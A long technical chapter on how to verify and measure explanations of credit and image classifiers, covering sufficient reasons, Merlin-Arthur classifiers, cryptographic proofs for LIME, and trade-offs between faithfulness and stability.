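Sufficient reasons restrict a model's owner as well as outsiders. The bank misled LIME and SHAP by hiding its postcode rule from artificial-looking files. This fails against sufficient reasons because their guarantee covers all files, including realistic ones. If changing only the postcode turns a refused applicant's file into another realistic file that the bank accepts, every sufficient reason for the refusal must include the postcode. But many recent methods let the free features vary only within a small range around their present values. If that range is too narrow for the postcode to change, the bank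 can leave it out again.

The bank can still choose which true reason to give. If the third feature in the table were sex instead of employment status, the reason "letter and tax return" would hide that the bank asks men and women for different documents. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* points out that when some sufficient reasons for a decision include a protected feature and others do not, that decision is unbiased, but the classifier is certain to make a biased decision about somebody else. An auditor therefore needs to see all the sufficient reasons, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

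### The work of finding a short reason

The usual way to find a sufficient reason is to start with every feature and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining features still guarantee the decision. The result depends on the order, so a bank that would rather not mention employment status can try removing it first.

Checking each removal on a neural network requires verification software, which calculates ranges of values layer by layer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1, and two classes that score 15 and 46. If the first input can be anything from 0 to 1, a neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ has a value between 3 and 5. At the output, the first class scores between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so the second and third inputs are sufficient to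 guarantee the second class.

Their method merges similar neurons into a smaller network with wider ranges. A set that is sufficient for the smaller network is always sufficient for the original. If the ranges overlap, the software splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Merging cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets, but the method is still far slower than Anchors, which estimates sufficiency by sampling.

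| Pictures | Anchors: sets that were sufficient | Anchors: time | Verified method: time | Pixels in verified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 0.6 seconds | 2 minutes | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 1.2 seconds | 20 minutes | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 17% | 0.1 seconds | 2.8 hours | 231 |

The verified sets were sufficient in every case, within a small range of pixel changes. The sizes in the last column come from time-limited runs, and longer runs might have produced smaller sets. Still, 204 pixels is about a quarter of a handwritten digit image, which is too much for a short explanation. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art networks.

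Finding the shortest sufficient reason is even harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares three kinds of model. For a weighted sum with a threshold, such as the first bank's points formula, a computer can find the shortest reason quickly by ranking the features by importance and keeping as many as it needs. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, although checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is easy. For neural networks with several layers, even that check is intractable in general, and finding the shortest reason is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ. It involves searching over possible sets of features and, for each set, over all values of the remaining features.

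A probabilistic guarantee is in general harder to compute than a strict one, because checking it means counting how many completions keep the decision instead of looking for a single exception. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) also proves that no efficient algorithm can come reasonably close to the smallest set of features in every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard even for readable models such as decision trees. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), it is NP-hard even to tell a tree with a very small and very good reason from one whose mildly good reasons all include almost every feature. These are worst-case results, and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) identifies types of tree for which the problem is tractable.

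Restricting the model helps more. If a network adds up a separate score for each feature, with no interactions, the number of verification queries grows only in proportion to the network's size. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the full Σ₂ᴾ difficulty returns when some scores depend on several features at once, even if the number of features per score has a fixed limit.

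They offer two ways around this. One is to let features interact only within small separate groups, in which case the method finds the shortest ordinary reason. The other allows interactions everywhere but requires a stronger guarantee, under which the decision must hold even if each score uses a different value for the same unfixed feature. In the bank's document rule, suppose one score gives a point to self-employed applicants with a tax return, the other gives a point to employees with a letter, and one point is enough for a loan. If only the two documents are fixed, the stronger guarantee allows the first score to be calculated as if the applicant were an employee and the second as if the same applicant were self-employed. The total is then zero, so the method rejects the two documents as a reason, even though every possible applicant with both would get the loan.

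On German Credit, reasons averaged 65% of the features under the stronger guarantee, compared with 31% for a network with small groups. Both networks were 72.5% accurate. For the network with small groups, removing features one at a time produced reasons containing 55% to 66% of the features and took 27 to 51 minutes per applicant, while the new method took under four minutes. All of these reasons cover only small changes to the free features. A bank that can accept limited interactions between features would do best with the small groups, which gave shorter reasons and didn't reduce accuracy on this dataset.

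### A helper and an adversary

A developer can test explanations against an opponent during training instead of analysing a finished model. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three programs. Merlin selects a small piece of the input to help a classifier, Arthur, reach the right answer, while Morgana selects a piece to make Arthur give the wrong one. Arthur receives only the piece, isn't told which program selected it, and may answer "don't know". Morgana resembles the sneaky role in prover-verifier training, but selects parts of the input instead of writing text.

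Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and of islands all contain both sea and sky. If Merlin sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, Arthur is always right, although neither patch distinguishes a boat from an island. Morgana breaks the code by sending sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better to answer "don't know" to both patches, and Merlin has to send a piece of the boat.

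Two error rates, which anyone can measure on test data, describe how well this has worked:

- **Completeness:** in each class, Arthur is right about at least a share 1 − ε_c of the inputs when Merlin chooses the piece.
- **Soundness:** in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class for at most a share ε_s of the inputs.

The guarantee concerns precision. Take a piece that Merlin has selected, look at all inputs that contain the same piece, and count how many belong to the same class. The average precision is at least

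1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The number α compares Morgana's success in finding misleading pieces with Merlin's in finding helpful ones, so it falls if Morgana is the weaker searcher. Finally, κ measures a quirk of the data that lets uninformative pieces pass.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with a set of pictures for which it equals 6. The first class has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of six fish. The second has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of all six fruit. Merlin sends a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. Arthur classifies six out of seven pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool him only on the pictures with six objects. Yet each fruit and each fish appears once in both classes, so each has a precision of 50%.

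With equal classes, α = 1, ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02, the guaranteed precision is 93% if κ is 1, 78% if κ is 10 and 44% if κ is 50. The last guarantee is worthless because it is below chance. Nobody can currently calculate κ for a complex dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is moderate, and they suspect that Merlin would struggle to exploit a large one. On handwritten digits, the precision they measured never fell below their bound.

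The researchers also tried to make the explanations hide discrimination. On census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men and let Merlin reveal one of 12 features, with a penalty for revealing sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the classifier could still discriminate by using the choice of feature as a code for sex. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin revealed sex despite a moderate penalty. A heavy penalty kept sex hidden, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped.

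The researchers had first removed the marital status and relationship features, which both correlate strongly with sex. With those features back in the data, Merlin could use them to communicate sex without deception, because they do carry that information. An auditor would have to recognise them as proxies for sex.

This guarantee restrains the owner more directly than the others do, because an auditor can run its own Morgana against the bank's Arthur. The auditor's Morgana has to search about as well as the bank's Merlin. That is realistic for a file with 14 features, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them, but it is hard for photographs. The bank also has to replace its ordinary classifier with one that works from fragments. The theory covers only two classes, and the tests used small datasets. The bound was loose for very small pieces, so the shortest explanations had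 the weakest guarantee.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

A bank could also commit to how it produces explanations by publishing the method, all its settings and the random seed before it sees any applications. This would stop it from switching methods or rerunning SHAP until it gets a convenient answer. If 5% of runs leave an embarrassing feature out of the explanation, a bank that runs SHAP 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one such run.

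The promise is easy to make, but someone has to check it. Applicants could compare explanations with one another and look for contradictions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) objects that this puts the whole burden on customers, who would each need many decisions paired with their explanations. An auditor with independent access to the model and the code would solve that problem, but banks keep their models confidential for commercial and legal reasons, and they could give the auditor a different model from the one that makes the decisions.

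Fixing the seed makes an explanation repeatable but no less arbitrary. Alice, whose three reasons on German Credit changed completely from run to run, would now get the same three every time and could not tell that another seed would have given her three different ones.

### Proving that the bank ran LIME

ExpProof uses cryptography instead of access to the model. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later claim that it came from different ones. With each decision, the bank sends a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that a calculation on secret numbers was correct without seeing the numbers.

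The seed is the sum of a random number the bank commits to in advance and another the customer sends, so neither side can control it. It determines the altered copies of the file that LIME generates. The proof also covers the model's prediction for each copy and the fit of the linear formula. Fitting the formula inside the proof would be slow, so the bank supplies the formula and a lower limit on the smallest achievable error, and the proof shows that the formula's error is close to that limit.

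For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof. The customer could check it in about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. Rounding the weights to four decimal places lowered test accuracy by about 1%. A variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision, and explains the model there, was at least as faithful as standard LIME, but its proof took nearly five minutes to generate.

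These proofs stop a bank from deciding with one model and explaining another, and from departing from the agreed explanation method, but they do not make the method's output faithful. A bank could commit to the classifier with the hidden postcode rule, run LIME on it as agreed, and send a valid proof with a false explanation. Yadav and colleagues say that their system cannot prevent a corrupted model, and suggest adding a cryptographic proof of how the bank trained it. They list faithfulness and stability as separate requirements.

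If the bank decides by a published rule list, a proof that it applied those rules to Mr Smith's file also proves that his explanation is faithful. The bank could not then fairwash its real model by publishing a second list that looks fairer, because it could not produce a valid proof for any decision on which the published list and the real model disagree.

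## Measuring the balance and setting it for a task

A cryptographic proof that the bank ran LIME does not show that the explanation is faithful or stable. Those properties have to be measured separately, and the results depend on the formulas used. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a survey that collected over 100 mathematical formulations of explanation properties, including more than 23 for stability.

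### Which changes to the input should count

If the small change in a stability test also turns a refusal into an approval, the explanation should change, because the decision is different. A test that includes such cases wrongly counts a change in the model's output as instability in the explanation.

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore discards every pair of images that the network puts in different classes. The researchers altered about 70,000 images in five ways and ran four attribution methods on four networks. On average, the class stayed the same for 35% of images after added noise and 31% after rotation, but for about 1% or less after a sideways shift, brightening or heavy compression. The rates are low partly because the researchers did not retrain the networks for two of the three datasets. The published rates are also not quite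 consistent, because the average for ImageNet (63%) is higher than the maximum rates for the five alterations allow.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar score the remaining pairs in three ways, because a map can change in one respect but not another. The table gives the ImageNet results. Rank agreement compares the order of all the scores, and a value of 0.5 means no relation. Top overlap compares the 100 highest scores out of about 150,000.

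| Method | Similarity of pattern | Rank agreement | Top overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every dataset and network. It usually computes its map on a grid of about 7 by 7 cells and then enlarges it, so small changes are lost before the maps are compared. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found lower stability under rotation than under noise and conclude that tests using only noise make explanations look too stable. That conclusion is less secure, because the benchmark compares the maps from before and after the rotation pixel by pixel, apparently without rotating the second one back. If the picture turns by 15 degrees and an accurate map turns with it, the map gets a lower stability score.

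Keeping the class the same may not be enough, since a network can move from 95% confidence to 51% without changing its answer. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two images as similar only if they are close together and the network's raw scores for the predicted class are close too:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ.

Their stability measure is the average distance between the explanations of such pairs. They find the pairs by training a small image generator for each picture.

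Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of networks, one trained properly and the other stopped early. On handwritten digits, the two were 99% and 69% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks, moving Integrated Gradients from last place to fourth on CIFAR-10. The new measure ranked them the same way for both. This shows the measure is consistent, but not that its ranking is correct. The researchers also set δ at 5. A difference of 5 in the raw score can change the odds of a class by a factor of about 150, so the outputs were only loosely similar.

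SmoothGrad came second for stability and last for faithfulness, which Kiourti and colleagues measured by removing pixels and checking whether the output fell more when the removed pixels had higher scores. They think this may indicate a trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

### A property of the network or of the method

Kiourti and colleagues want a stability score that describes the attribution method, regardless of which network is being explained. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a stability score for a network is meaningless unless the attribution method is also specified. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's maps at two stages of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows how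 much the highlighted areas of the two maps overlapped, where 1 is complete overlap.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

A developer using only LayerCAM would pick InceptionV3 as the most stable network, while one using only Grad-CAM++ would pick DenseNet201. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.72 with LayerCAM to 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. A firm could exploit this by publishing only the better figure. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two mathematically different methods, and medical device makers to name their explanation method when they apply for approval.

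The evidence supports naming the method. But Elangovan and Ting overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal, since ResNet50V2 came last both times. The networks also kept learning between the two stages, so some of the change in the maps may faithfully reflect changes in the networks. Stability across training stages is a different property from stability under noise, so the results do not contradict those of Kiourti and colleagues.

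### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Faithfulness has the same problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity, the measure from Yeh and colleagues. The other two are comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls without the features that the explanation names, and sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains with only those features.

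One of their examples, about a refused borrower, shows how a conflict can arise. Late payments add 3 points to the borrower's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. The table compares the reasons when the refusal letter can give only one.

| Reason | Fall in risk if corrected alone | Risk left if it is the only fault | Shapley value |
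|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the short history above late payments, because correcting it removes 4 points instead of 3. Sufficiency ranks late payments higher, because a short history is harmless by itself. A letter listing the factors with the two largest Shapley values would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two faults would help the borrower more. If the bank had recorded the use of credit wrongly, the letter would give the borrower no reason to check it.

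Correcting one fault at a time is also unreliable. If the bank penalized anyone with at least one of two faults, a borrower with both would gain nothing by correcting only one, so comprehensiveness would be zero for each fault.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of reasons could mean that those reasons were necessary for the model's output, that they were enough to produce it, or that they contributed most to it. The explanation's purpose has to determine which is meant. American lenders, for example, must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender scored. The official guidance prescribes no single method for choosing them. One of its examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues prefer this to a comparison with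 an excellent customer because it shows where the application fell short.

These disagreements are also common outside credit. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compared many measures and found that most ranked the methods inconsistently and agreed little with one another. It found no measure that was best in general, and recommends a pilot study on a few images to choose measures that suit the task.

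Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, try to measure the conflict itself. They calculate an index of how strongly two criteria conflict for a single input, and use a generalised eigen-analysis to find where in the attribution the conflict lies. This kind of analysis compares two squared measures, uᵀAu and uᵀBu, where u is a change to the scores and the matrices A and B define the measures. It looks for the changes that affect one measure much more than the other by solving

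Au = μBu.

Many measures can take this squared form. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) shows it for infidelity and average sensitivity, among others. This is useful because two criteria may conflict over only a few features, and a developer who knows which ones can leave the rest of the explanation unchanged.

### Writing the balance as a formula

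Most attribution methods favour one property without revealing how much of another they give up. Tadesse and colleagues instead choose the scores directly, with a method called Property Optimized Explanations. For a fixed set of inputs, it finds the scores that minimise

λ_F × faithfulness loss + λ_R × stability loss + λ_S × smoothness loss + λ_C × complexity loss.

The user sets the four weights. If wₙ is the list of scores for input xₙ, the losses are

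- **Faithfulness:** Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖², the distance between the scores and the model's gradient.
- **Stability:** Σₙ,ₘ sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖², the difference between the explanations of two inputs, where sₙₘ is larger for more similar inputs.
- **Smoothness:** Σₙ Σᵢ,ⱼ tᵢⱼ (wₙᵢ − wₙⱼ)², the difference between the scores of related features, such as neighbouring pixels, where tᵢⱼ is larger for more closely related ones.
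- **Complexity:** Σₙ Σᵢ |wₙᵢ|, the total size of the scores, which pushes small ones to zero.

If the stability loss compares every pair of inputs, it is zero only if all inputs have the same explanation. The faithfulness loss is zero only if each explanation equals the gradient at its input. Both losses can therefore be zero only if the gradient is the same everywhere, which means the model is linear.

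A linear model is necessary for a perfect result on all four measures, but it isn't enough. The first bank's points formula has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and −1, so an accurate explanation of it cannot give every feature the same score. The explanation also has a complexity loss above zero, as does any accurate explanation of a model that uses its inputs.

When new inputs arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues leave out complexity and turn the problem into Gaussian process regression, a standard way of fitting a smooth curve to noisy measurements. They treat each gradient as a noisy measurement of a hidden explanation that changes little between similar inputs.

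Tests of Property Optimized Explanations mainly used simple formulas with three features. The method reached the whole range of best available balances between faithfulness and stability. A method that blends existing explanations was limited by the explanations it blended, and one based on random search left gaps in the range. The comparison favours Property Optimized Explanations, which minimise the same losses that the test measures, and it involved no readers. Some versions are also slow. But the weights are at least visible, so an auditor can ask why a bank chose them.

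### Settings that lose on both counts

A trade-off is unavoidable only when no other explanation would improve one property without harming another. Tadesse and colleagues found that common methods often produce explanations that don't meet this condition. When they varied the amount of noise in SmoothGrad and the sampling width in a simplified version of LIME, the explanations in some cases became both less faithful and less stable.

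The reason is easy to see for SmoothGrad because its average has an exact formula for simple curves. The table shows the effect of noise with standard deviation s.

| Model | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Differences between inputs | Error against the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3s² | Stay the same | Grows |
| eˣ | eˣ | e^(s²/2) × eˣ | Grow | Grows |
| x + sin(3x) | 1 + 3cos(3x) | 1 + 3e^(−9s²/2) cos(3x) | Shrink | Grows |

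For the cubic curve, smoothing adds the same amount to every score, which reduces faithfulness without improving stability. For the exponential curve, noise with s = 1 makes every score 65% too large and increases the differences between the scores of different inputs by the same proportion. This happens because the curve gets steeper to the right, so the steeper parts dominate the average. Tan and Tian's proof that smoothing stabilises explanations must therefore use conditions, or a measure of stability, that exclude this case.

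Only the rippled curve shows a real trade-off. The plain gradient is better on both counts for the exponential and at least as good on both for the cubic, so smoothing is a poor choice for those two curves. Tadesse and colleagues found that smoothing was also worse on both counts for sin(e^(x/10)), which had hardly any ripple to smooth away because it covers only about a sixth of a wave over the range they tested.

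A developer can check for this by plotting both losses at several settings, including no smoothing. The developer should discard any setting that is worse than another on both losses, whatever the reader needs.

### What people could do with each kind

Nofshin and colleagues tested whether different tasks need explanations with different properties. They optimised some attributions only for faithfulness. They made others stable, sparse or both, and kept them as faithful as those constraints allowed. They first ran the experiment on simulated users, which were small decision trees, to choose promising combinations.

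They then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants treated imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Each person saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples with the right answers and then answered 30 questions. Each group had about ten people.

| Task | Best explanation in the simulation | Result with people |
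|---|---|---|
| Did the decision use a forbidden feature? | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others |
| Would the score rise or fall if one measurement changed? | Stable | Stable clearly beat only sparse, but beat all three others among the top half |
| What will the model decide? | Faithful or sparse | Faithful beat stable and sparse combined; sparse had no clear advantage |

The forbidden feature often scored only about 0.05, and sparse explanations dropped it. People with faithful explanations learned to check whether its score was exactly zero. In the what-if task, the model had a steady trend with ripples on top, much like x + sin(3x). A faithful explanation described the ripple at the starting point, while a stable one described the trend, which mattered more for changes of the size used in the questions.

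Of 17 differences the simulation predicted, seven appeared among all participants and 13 among the top half of each group. The second figure is weaker evidence because Nofshin and colleagues picked those people by their results, which left about five per group. Some participants seemed to have worked out how to use the explanation, while others seemed to be guessing. The researchers had also chosen models in which the properties conflict, and many test questions on which simulated users had done better with the expected explanation. The study therefore shows that the best property can depend on the task, but it probably exaggerates how much the task usually matters.

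*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also tested what-if questions, with 20 people per group. Participants were right 69% of the time with LIME and 41% with SHAP, though results varied widely between people. Shapley values compare an input with an average one, so they may be the wrong tool for predicting the effect of a change.

The main evidence on detecting bias comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 1,150 people. In one, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants, in groups of about 30, studied images with the network's answers, and all but one group also saw saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers on new images without maps. By the third session, those who had trained without maps were right 63% of the time, compared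 with 73% for those who had trained with plain gradients, 78% with SmoothGrad and 84% with Grad-CAM.

This study compared whole methods that differ in many ways, so it does not establish that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for detecting bias, though Tadesse and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. Grad-CAM highlights broad, soft regions, which suit a large cue such as a field of snow but might hide a small one, such as a hospital's label in the corner of a scan. The advantage also disappeared on other tasks. When people had to predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet, no method improved on training without maps, and Grad-CAM users did about 10% worse. Colin and colleagues found that standard faithfulness measures did not predict which methods would help people.

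There is also some evidence that legibility can make errors harder to catch. In the experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that Krishna and colleagues cite, readable models made people worse at catching mistakes. According to Nofshin and colleagues, the experiment also tested how compactness affects people's ability to predict a model's output. Students' ratings of smoothed saliency maps and readers' trust in fluent paragraphs cannot replace such tests.

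### One credit model, two readers

Nofshin and colleagues motivate their study with two readers of a loan decision. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an employee checks whether the model used an illegal feature. Suppose Mr Smith's bank replaces its points formula with a network, and he is again one point short. If we measure income in units of 10,000 euros and time in the job in units of five years, then on average one unit of either adds a point and each missed payment subtracts one. The network also subtracts 0.05 points for anyone from his district.

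The effect of income comes in waves. If u is Mr Smith's extra income, it adds u + 0.1 sin(4πu) points. The gradient for income therefore swings between −0.26 and 2.26 every 5,000 euros, and at his present income it is 2.26. The table shows the scores that two choices of weights would give him. (The calculation averages the losses over refused applicants whose incomes are spread evenly along the waves.)

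| Reader and weights | Income | Time in job | Missed payments | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor: faithfulness 1, all others 0 | 2.26 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| Applicant: faithfulness 1, stability 20, complexity 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0 |

Smoothness has no weight in either row, because the entries in a credit file don't have neighbours the way pixels do. The stability loss compares only refused applicants, since someone who got the loan should have a different explanation. A careful bank would also give more weight to pairs with similar scores.

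Mr Smith needs the second row. He can test it by raising the income in his file by the amount it implies and running the network again. From the score of 0.97, he would estimate that he needs about 10,300 euros more, and with that increase he gets the loan. From the auditor's row, he would estimate 4,400 euros, but that would raise his score by only 0.38 points and he would still be refused.

The auditor needs the explanation in the first row, because the one in the second leaves out the district. The right test for this omission is to change only the district in real applicants' files and see whether the scores change. They change by 0.05 points, whereas the second explanation predicts no change. A stability test would not expose the omission, and fidelity would hardly show it, because the district changes the decision only for people within 0.05 points of the threshold.

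The bank should not choose the auditor's weights. A complexity weight of 0.1 is enough to remove the district and lowers the other scores by only 0.05, so the explanation would otherwise look almost the same. The formula also has no term for manipulation resistance, so even the most faithful weights would make the district look trivial if the bank hid it behind large slopes that cancel out, as in the tax example. Changing the district in real files would still reveal its effect, as long as the network can't distinguish the altered files from real ones.
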